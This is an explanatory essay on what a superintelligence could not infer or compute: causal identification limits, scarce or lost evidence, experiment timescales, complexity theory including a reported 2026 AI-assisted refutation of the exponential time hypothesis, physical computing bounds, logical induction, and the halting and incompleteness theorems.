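Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients chose to take a drug and 280 of them (70%) recovered, while 300 of the other 600 (50%) recovered without it. The higher recovery rate among those who took the drug doesn't prove that it works, because we don't know how many of the 600 would have recovered with it or how many of the 400 would have recovered without it. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 88%, and if nobody had, anywhere from 30% to 70%. The drug's average effect therefore lies between −42 and +58 percentage points. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this interval is always 100 points wide and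 always includes zero, so we can never prove from observation without assumptions that a treatment has any average effect.

More detail about the patients may change the picture completely:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 246 of 300 recovered (82%) | 164 of 200 recovered (82%) |
| Severe illness | 34 of 100 recovered (34%) | 136 of 400 recovered (34%) |

Within each group, people who took the drug did as well as those who didn't. Those who took it did better overall only because more of them were mildly ill. If severity is the only thing that influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, the drug has no average effect. But these figures can't rule out another common influence, such as income, that hides a benefit or a harm.

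The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest is about seeing, such as how a symptom should change our belief about a disease. The next is about doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The highest is about imagining, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

Two lamps show why seeing does not settle questions about doing. Suppose they are always on together or off together, and are on half of the time. Three kinds of wiring would explain this:

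| Wiring | What an observer sees | Chance that the right lamp is on if someone forces the left one on |
|---|---|---|
| The left lamp controls the right | The lamps always match | 100% |
| The right lamp controls the left | The lamps always match | 50% |
| A hidden switch controls both | The lamps always match | 50% |

No amount of watching the lamps would show how they are wired. Forcing the left lamp on and off a few times would show whether it controls the right one, and doing the same with the right lamp would distinguish the other two cases.

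Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) generalise this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on unobserved background factors, and includes a probability distribution over those factors. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels for almost all such models. They stress that no amount of computing time, memory or data changes this.

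"Almost all" here means that exceptions can exist, but a model picked at random would have zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that there are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. Without assumptions, observation never determines the effects of every possible intervention.

With the right assumptions, observation can be enough to determine cause and effect. According to Ibeling and Icard, it reveals the whole causal model if all effects are linear and the background factors are independent of one another and do not follow a bell curve. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can also compute the effects of an action. For example, physicists don't need to move the moon to check that it causes the tides, because they can calculate its pull from laws they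 tested in other ways. A superintelligence that understood the chemistry of the body much better than we do might therefore need fewer drug trials. But part of its knowledge would have to come from earlier interventions or from assumptions, since observation alone could not have supplied it.

### What a perfect experiment leaves out

In a randomised trial, something like a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The outcomes patients would have had in the other group are therefore missing at random, which lets researchers estimate the drug's average effect. In practice, some patients drop out or ignore their instructions, so it is no longer entirely random who takes the drug and whose outcomes are recorded.

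Even a flawless trial can leave questions at Pearl's highest level unanswered, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. Suppose that half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, because half of the patients would recover anyway and the rest never would. Or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, however many patients take part, but the drug helps none of the patients in the first case and half of them in the second. As Pearl writes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), we cannot re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

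Ibeling and Icard construct pairs of models like this one and also conclude that any assumption strong enough to allow all such counterfactual inferences cannot be verified, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment. A superintelligence could adopt such an assumption, and it might be true, but no statistical test could confirm it.

This result concerns counterfactuals in general, and experiments often narrow down particular ones. If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% without it, then the drug must save between 80% and 90% of them. A new instrument can narrow the range further. If a genetic test could separate the patients whom the drug cures from those whom it harms, a trial within each group would leave no uncertainty, because everyone in the first group would recover with the drug and nobody without it, and the reverse would happen in the second.

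### Three frames of a falling apple

Another dispute is over how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, flickering stars encode pictures of another universe, with one picture of about four million bits arriving every ten years. The story's humans, who are much cleverer than we are, work out most of that universe's physics after a few pictures. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

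Yudkowsky accepts that data can reveal only so much, since we can't expect one extra bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even within this limit, a million useful bits, about what a small image file holds, could in principle pick out one hypothesis among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally probable ones.

Most bits are not that useful, however. "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?", a 2023 reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the world. The first few frames of the apple would be very informative, because two frames in which it has turned slightly could show that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third could show that its speed is changing. But once the reasoner has established that the apple accelerates at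 a constant rate, frame 2,001 would add almost nothing.

The frames also lack the evidence that would support Newton's theory that all masses attract one another. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them by only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze pushes them billions of times harder than this attraction does. On a webcam, the apples appear to fall side by side without attracting each other. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, the British scientist Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

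Other explanations fit the frames just as well. The ground might pull everything down with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The pictures might not even show a real apple. titotal's article opens with what look like photographs of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Someone with a prior that favours simplicity could consider this explanation less probable, because a world with an animator in it is more complicated than a world with an apple. That judgement depends on the prior, since the pixels are the same either way.

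Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal reads Yudkowsky's passage as saying that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability and general relativity a fairly high one. titotal's reply to that claim is convincing. The two theories' predictions for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, so they predict the same pixels. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two theories predict equally well does not change their relative odds.

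But Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity as a hypothesis. Thinking of a hypothesis depends more on mathematics and imagination than on data, and he notes that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. titotal's spaceship supports Yudkowsky's case, because Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from the inside. titotal's reply doesn't rule out that a superintelligence would think of the theory by the third frame, though nobody can show that it would.

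Having the right hypothesis early can be very useful. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The discrepancy, now put at 43 arcseconds per century, went unexplained for 56 years, until Einstein accounted for it with general relativity in 1915. A superintelligence with the same evidence might have found the theory much sooner. But if it had only a webcam and an apple, it would first have needed a telescope to collect that evidence.

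### Lost traces and distant galaxies

Telescopes can't help when the evidence no longer exists in any usable form. If someone burned a letter a hundred years ago, the known laws of physics suggest that the information in it survived, spread across the ash, smoke and light of the fire. But the light that escaped into space is now a hundred light years away, and nothing can catch up with it.

Better tools sometimes recover evidence that seemed lost. In 2008 astronomers analysed light from an exploding star that Tycho Brahe had seen in 1572. This light arrived later because dust clouds had reflected it towards Earth by a longer route. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79. A superintelligence would probably recover much more. But if two different letters would have left the same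 accessible traces, no analysis can tell which one someone burned, just as nobody could recover the two numbers in the first section from their sum. Only a copy made before the fire would help. A superintelligence could keep far better records than people do, but only from the time it began operating.

In other cases the record survives but contains too few examples. Dominitz and Manski point out that there is only one climate history, so several climate models can fit it reasonably well and still forecast different amounts of warming. Better measurements and a better understanding of clouds would help researchers choose among the models, but nobody can repeat the twentieth century with different emissions.

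Distance can put evidence out of reach as well. The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it continues as the standard cosmological model predicts, light that leaves today from a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away will never reach us. We can still see many of those galaxies as they were long ago, because their old light is still arriving, but no telescope will ever show what is happening in them now. This applies to more than nine tenths of the volume of the observable universe. A superintelligence could not solve the problem by sending out copies of itself, since a copy that travelled far enough to see those events could never send its findings home. It could only infer by induction that distant regions resemble nearby ones. The limit depends on the cosmological model, and cosmologists are still testing whether the acceleration will last.

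### Experiments that take time

Much evidence does not exist yet, and someone has to wait for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats waiting as one of the main limits on what AI can achieve. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his ideas, lists the five limits that he identifies:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems require new data.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
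- People may resist a change, or the work may not be able to proceed without them.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) discusses how AI could compress a century of biomedical progress into a decade. It lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The first two are gaps in the evidence. The fourth restricts what a reasoner may do rather than what it can infer. A rule that a trial needs volunteers is one example. Amodei does not consider the five limits crippling.

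How much a superintelligence could speed up research depends on how much of the waiting it can avoid. Suppose a project takes ten years, including seven spent waiting for results. A machine that thinks infinitely fast but runs the same experiments would still need seven years. A machine that chooses better experiments might save much more. Imagine 64 possible explanations of a disease, and experiments that each take a year and give a yes-or-no result. Testing the explanations one at a time may take 63 years. Designing each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations reduces that to six. If the explanations are numbered in binary and six experiments can test all six digits at once, the answer takes one year. More intelligence can't shorten that year unless it finds a faster experiment, a sufficiently accurate simulation or an answer in existing data.

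Faster experiments often measure an early sign instead of the outcome that matters, so data on that outcome are still missing. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. In 1989 its organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo, even though both drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A superintelligence with a better understanding of the heart might have predicted this. With only the heartbeat data, it would have had to assume that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths, or wait for data on deaths.

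## The cost of computation and the limits of deduction in practice

A reasoner can have all the evidence it needs and still not know what follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer because there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. Only computation is missing, so no experiment or new instrument would help.

### Logical omniscience

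Standard theories of knowledge cannot represent this kind of ignorance. In the usual model, a person knows a claim if it is true in every possible world that fits their information. The answer to the chess question is the same in every possible world, so by this definition everyone already knows it. The definition also implies that anyone who knows some premises knows everything that follows from them, as the logically omniscient Bayesian in the first section does.

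Probability theory makes the same assumption. Its rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a distant digit of π would therefore have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Theorists keep the assumption because it makes their models much simpler, and because the models describe how beliefs should fit together rather than how anyone arrives at them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a warning from Alan Turing that it is very useful but wrong to assume that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it".

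No finite reasoner can be logically omniscient, because a single belief has infinitely many consequences. A more modest goal is to know every consequence that has a reasonably short proof. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. No program can answer some questions, however long it runs, but a computer can always answer this one by checking every string of up to n symbols. There are about 2ⁿ such strings if the symbols are binary digits. Aaronson notes that for n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

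Gödel wondered whether there is a much faster way to search for proofs. If there were, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, except for choosing axioms. One would pick a maximum proof length n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size n of its input. They usually count the steps in the worst case, the input of size n that takes the most steps. They call an algorithm efficient if this count grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

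P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. For example, a completed Sudoku is easy to check, even if it was hard to complete. Gödel's question is essentially whether P = NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Almost all complexity theorists assume the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. The problem 3-SAT, described in the first section, is one of the hardest in NP because an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every other NP problem.

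The difference between efficient and inefficient algorithms determines how much a faster computer helps:

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 86 | 114 |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 |

In the last row, as with the sealed program in the first section, every additional variable doubles the work, so a million times more computation adds only 20 variables. The third row is a 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives as an example of a method that beats exhaustive search. With 10¹⁸ steps, it solves larger problems than exhaustive search does with a million times as many steps. A better algorithm can therefore help more than a great deal of extra hardware, though this one still takes exponential time.

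The division between efficient and inefficient algorithms is crude. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, though it takes fewer than three steps when n is 100 million, and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, though it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps when n is 2. Aaronson raises this objection and replies that in practice efficient algorithms have usually turned out to be fast and inefficient ones slow.

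Some problems provably require exponential time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no efficient algorithm can decide who wins from every position of chess on an n × n board. This theorem also applies to a superintelligence, but it does not show how hard chess is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. As Aaronson points out, nobody has proved such a result for any problem in NP.

### The cost of applying Bayes' rule

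Bayes' rule requires averaging over all the hypotheses, and n yes-or-no unknowns have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, reduce this work by recording which unknowns directly influence which others. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

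One can see why by turning a 3-SAT problem into a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin, and each condition becomes a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy it. Further nodes combine these into a final one, which is true when all the conditions hold. The probability that the final node is true is then

(number of solutions) / 2ⁿ

Anyone who could calculate this probability exactly could see whether it was zero, and would therefore know whether the 3-SAT problem had a solution.

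In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that finding even rough answers is NP-hard. Suppose that a method estimates conditional probabilities with an error always below one half, which is barely better than answering "50%" every time. We use it to estimate the probability that the first coin shows heads, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is above 50%, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads there. If not, the true probability is below 100%, so some solution has tails. We fix the first coin to that side and repeat the process for each remaining coin. If a solution exists, the coins form one after n estimates.

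If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can apply Bayes' rule to every Bayesian network, even approximately. This limit would apply to a superintelligence as well as to humans, so both would have to fall short of the ideal Bayesian in some cases.

### Why most cases are easier

A worst-case theorem shows only that some inputs are hard. If a network is a tree, with only one path between any two unknowns, exact inference takes work roughly proportional to the number of unknowns. Dagum and Luby also showed in 1997 that approximate inference is efficient in a large class of networks that have no probabilities very close to zero. The coin network above is hard because its nodes follow strict logical rules, which give many combinations a probability of zero.

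Engineers who design computer chips routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those problems have regularities that a program can exploit. Even random problems are often easy. A random 3-SAT problem with few conditions per variable usually has many solutions, and when there are many conditions, a program tends to reach a contradiction quickly. The hardest problems are in between, near 4.26 conditions per variable.

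Other problems are hard because people designed them to be. Multiplying two large n-digit primes takes about n² steps, while the fastest factoring method known when Aaronson wrote his essay took about 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Much internet encryption depends on this gap. Such encryption requires randomly chosen numbers to be hard to factor, which P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee. A superintelligence might find most naturally occurring problems easy and still be unable to solve one that a person had designed in a few seconds to be hard.

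### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. The 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT takes about 2⁰·⁶⁹ⁿ steps on a problem with n variables, and later algorithms lowered the 0.69 to about 0.39. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can lower it below some fixed number greater than zero. Better algorithms could then solve somewhat larger problems, but the number of steps would still double each time a fixed number of variables was added.

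On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms, described in the first section, that have no such floor. Their exponent is n · log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, the exponent is n divided by about 1.4 for a million variables, about 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰, and about 15 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. There are three yes-or-no variables and two conditions, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", and the task is to count the assignments that satisfy both. The answer is five out of eight. If the conditions had no variable in common, we could count the solutions for each separately and multiply, which saves an enormous amount of work in large problems. Here they share variable 2, so the method changes the problem and then works back:

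1. In the second condition, replace variable 2 with a blend, (1 − T) times variable 2 plus T times variable 3. The count now depends on T, and in this example it is 5 − 2T.
2. Set T to 1. The second condition becomes "3 or 3", so the two conditions no longer share a variable. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Work out how fast the count changes at T = 1. The slope is −2.
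4. Follow the line back to T = 0, where the problem is the original one. The count there is 3 + 2 = 5.

In a large problem the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs its value, its slope and further rates of change at several values of T. Those rates involve the shared variables again. Much of the proof's difficulty is in showing that they can be computed in well under 2ⁿ steps.

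OpenAI did not state the algorithm's constant factor, so Dias and Lima tried different values and calculated when the algorithm would beat exhaustive search. A factor of 2 would require about 10³² variables, and a factor of 3 about 10¹²⁶. They then extracted the actual constants from OpenAI's other method, which has the better running time. When the number of conditions per variable is limited, that method's proof guarantees no gain until the total number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits, which is a larger problem than any computer could ever store.

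The result does not resolve P versus NP. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP can be true without it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps, which would refute the hypothesis even though its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n. The new algorithms are even slower. Impagliazzo told AFP, in the interview The Standard published, that the result does not threaten security, though extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

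### How far the checks have got

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language used for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker running time than the paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. This is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that volunteers re-ran both Lean proofs with independent checkers. Neither company had proved in Lean that its formal model of a computer matches the standard one, but outside researchers did so between 2 and 5 November.

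Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising the independent review. They still have to judge whether the formal definitions match the textbook hypothesis and check the sharper running time in OpenAI's paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) states that OpenAI recruited the three, but they took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. They had not reached a verdict on 7 November, and Novaknown reported on 28 November that no human had yet confirmed either proof.

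Anthropic used AI models, including other instances of the ones that wrote the proof, to compare its Lean version with the printed one. These instances may misread the theorem in the same way, so a proof that people can follow would be a valuable check. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

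### What the refutation changes

Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV. But many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under the 1990 conjecture described in the first section. For example, for the version of 3-SAT that one can draw on paper without crossing lines, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm substantially faster than 2 to the power √n. Brunner and colleagues show that the weaker conjecture still rules out a running time of 2 to the power n⁰·⁴⁹. Some finer distinctions are lost, such as whether a running time grows like 2ᵏ or like 2 to the power k log k.

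If the claims hold, some other problems also have algorithms that run faster than the supposed minimum time. One is vertex cover, the task of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why others don't obviously benefit. If the chosen points must also be connected to one another, a natural translation into 3-SAT takes about n log n variables instead of n, where n is the number of points. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent larger than n, which is worse than trying every set of points.

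Brunner and colleagues have also planned for the failure of the 1990 conjecture. They would then assume only that the exponent is at least some small fixed power of the input length L. If that failed too, they would assume only that the required computation grows faster than 2^((log L)^k) for any fixed k. P = NP would require every conjecture on their list to fail.

### Limits that AI has helped to prove

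AI systems have helped to prove limits as well as remove them. According to Alkan, an AI system has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a limit on what quantum computers can do, proposed in 2009. The conjecture concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and can learn about the string only by querying individual bits. If a quantum algorithm needs T queries, then for almost all strings an ordinary algorithm can closely estimate how likely the quantum one is to answer "yes", and the number of queries it needs is at most some fixed power of T.

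The reasoning starts from an older result that the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. The conjecture states that if such a polynomial varies much from string to string, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. The ordinary algorithm queries that bit, substitutes its value, and repeats until little variation remains.

A superintelligence with a quantum computer would therefore still need to exploit some structure to get an exponential saving in queries for such questions. The quantum algorithm for factoring exploits a sequence of numbers that repeats at regular intervals, and almost no random string repeats this way. The theorem does not cover problems with long answers instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage on random inputs for one such problem in 2022.

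A more recent claim shows how little anyone has proved about the amount of computation ordinary problems need. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a long preprint on multiplying matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another result in it. To check whether a list of n items contains a duplicate, a circuit of logic gates would need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some constant a above zero. Nobody has independently verified this. If correct, it would be a breakthrough, because earlier lower bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only proportional to n. Researchers conjecture that 3-SAT needs far more than any fixed power of n, which is well beyond anything they can prove.

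A conjectured limit on computation partly reflects which algorithms people have failed to find, and a superintelligence might find them. Agreement among experts is useful evidence, but they were wrong about the exponential time hypothesis, and Alkan reports Impagliazzo's remark that most researchers had expected stricter versions to be refuted first. Anyone arguing that a task is beyond a superintelligence should therefore state which conjecture the argument depends on and use the weakest one that is enough. The refutation in October meant revising arguments that assumed the exponential time hypothesis, but not those that assumed only P ≠ NP.

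### Physical bounds on computing

Physics limits computation even if no theorem about algorithms does. Four estimates are especially well known:

| Source | What it limits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Rolf Landauer, 1961 | Least energy needed to erase one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Hans Bremermann, 1962 | Speed at which matter can process information | 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
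| Jacob Bekenstein, 1981 | Information that a region can hold | 3 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within a radius of 10 cm |
| Seth Lloyd, 2002 | Operations the observable universe can have performed since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ |

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, though each of its steps would have to be reversible. Bremermann derived his bound from the energy contained in matter (E = mc²) and the quantum-mechanical relation between energy and frequency. Physicists have since refined his argument. Engineers don't know how to build a computer that comes close to the bound.

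Exponential growth reaches even these huge numbers quickly. A one-kilogram computer at Bremermann's limit would be about 10³² times as fast as a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each additional variable doubles the work, the faster computer could handle only about 107 more variables in the same time. Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations are about 2³⁹⁹, so an exhaustive search through 400 variables would need more operations than the universe can have performed so far. Quantum search, which needs roughly the square root of the number of steps, would raise that threshold to about 800 variables.

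Yet engineers solve satisfiability problems with far more than 800 variables on ordinary computers. The physical bounds rule out blind search, but a method that exploits a problem's structure may need only a tiny fraction of those steps. Anyone who uses Lloyd's number to argue that a superintelligence could not solve a problem therefore also has to show that no such method exists, which again relies on theorems and conjectures about algorithms.

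### Degrees of belief about logical questions

A reasoner that cannot work out everything still needs sensible degrees of belief about claims it has neither proved nor refuted. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to assign a 10% probability to it being 7. Many mathematicians are confident in the Riemann hypothesis, despite having no accepted proof, because it has passed every numerical test. Standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1 in both cases. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to uncertainty about the world.

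*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. It describes a market in which people can buy shares in these claims. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The market sets new prices every day while a separate program slowly proves theorems.

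The traders are all the strategies a computer can carry out efficiently. The prices satisfy the theory's criterion if no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. A classic argument for the ordinary rules of probability also rests on avoiding bets that guarantee a loss, even against opponents who can see every logical consequence. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against opponents with limited computation.

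Suppose a program prints one number a day and every number is even, but nobody has proved that they always will be. If the market kept pricing "tomorrow's number is even" at 50 cents, a simple trader could buy that share every day and profit forever. The criterion therefore forces the price towards $1, with or without a proof. If the numbers were even half the time and no efficient strategy could predict which ones, the price would have to settle near 50 cents.

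Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method can meet the criterion. It lists the possible traders one by one, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the traders as a group cannot gain more than a tiny amount. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders may change only gradually as prices change. As a result, the price of each claim settles at a limit, which is $1 for a claim that the program can prove and $0 for one that it can refute. These limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n also approaches $1 as n grows, even if proving that theorem would take far longer than n days.

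The method is impractical despite these guarantees. It finds its prices by brute-force search, so the computation it needs grows far too quickly for real use. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. The prices for the first billion days could be nonsense and the method would still satisfy the criterion, because the traders' profits in that time are finite. The slow learners in the section on induction had the same weakness.

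A real superintelligence would need faster, rougher ways to estimate what it hasn't worked out. It would also have to decide how much computation to use on each question, and calculating the best amount takes computation too. Chess programs already make this decision. They search some moves ahead, stop when they reach their time limit, and choose a move by estimating the value of positions they haven't fully analysed.

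## What a reasoner cannot prove or predict about itself

A reasoner deciding how long to work on a problem would like to know whether its calculation will ever finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program. He did this by constructing a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed predictor forecasts. The proofs of most known limits on what a reasoner can establish about itself use the same idea.

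### The halting problem

The proof assumes that a perfect predictor exists and then shows that it must make a mistake:

1. Suppose that a program H reads the text of any program together with an input, and always reports correctly whether that program "stops" or "runs forever" on that input.
2. Write a second program, D. It reads the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program does when its input is its own text.
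3. If H reports "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops.

H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such H exists. The proof assumes nothing about H's speed or memory, so it applies to any computable superintelligence. This is the weaker kind of limit described in the first section, because another program may be right about D.

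The difficulty comes only from programs that never stop. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but no amount of waiting shows that a program still running won't stop a minute later.

Real computers have limited memory, which changes the problem. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. A second machine with about twice the memory could therefore simulate the first for 2ⁿ steps and see whether it stops. For 400 bits, the number of steps exceeds the limit given earlier for the whole observable universe. A machine also can't use this method on itself, because it would need about twice the memory it has.

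Brcic and Yampolskiy describe Rice's theorem as a generalisation of Turing's result, from whether a program stops to other behaviour. If some programs have a certain property of their outputs and others lack it, no program can determine for every program whether it has that property. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this to argue that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence without ever making a mistake or missing a case, and that a system therefore cannot certify its own.

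The theorem excludes an infallible certificate for all agents, but one can still get good evidence about a particular agent. Majumdar's definition limits the agent's time and memory, so one can check whether it succeeds at a given task by letting it try. Its results on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would show its success rate to within about one percentage point. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes a common use of the theorem, arguing that it doesn't show in general that traits such as being intelligent, moral or safely contained are undecidable.

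### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on proof in 1930. His theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The theorems apply to any system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- F can do a certain amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication.
- A program can list F's axioms.

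The first theorem implies that there is a statement of arithmetic that F neither proves nor refutes. The second implies that F cannot prove that it is consistent.

The halting problem gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version of the first theorem. Suppose that everything F proves about programs is true. If F could also prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it runs forever, we could solve the halting problem by listing F's proofs until one settled the case. Solving the halting problem is impossible, so some program runs forever although F cannot prove that it does.

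Gödel instead constructed a sentence G for which F proves the following equivalence: G is true exactly if F does not prove G. If F proved G, F could verify that proof by arithmetic and would therefore also prove "F proves G". By the equivalence it would then prove the negation of G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and so G is true. (Showing that F doesn't refute G either took a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 by using a different sentence.)

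The second theorem follows because F can reproduce most of this reasoning. F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which we have just seen it cannot do.

All three conditions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives examples of weaker theories that are complete, such as elementary geometry and arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every statement in either theory. A system that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also be complete, but no program could list its axioms.

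### Why more axioms do not close the gap

We could add G to F as a new axiom. The stronger system proves G, but it still meets the three conditions and so has an unprovable sentence of its own. Adding that sentence produces a third system with the same problem. Even if we add the whole infinite series of such sentences at once, a program can still list the axioms, so the theorem applies again.

No computable reasoner can have a single consistent list of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic. People often take Gödel to have shown that some truths have no proof at all, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any given statement is provable in some system, if only because one can adopt it as an axiom.

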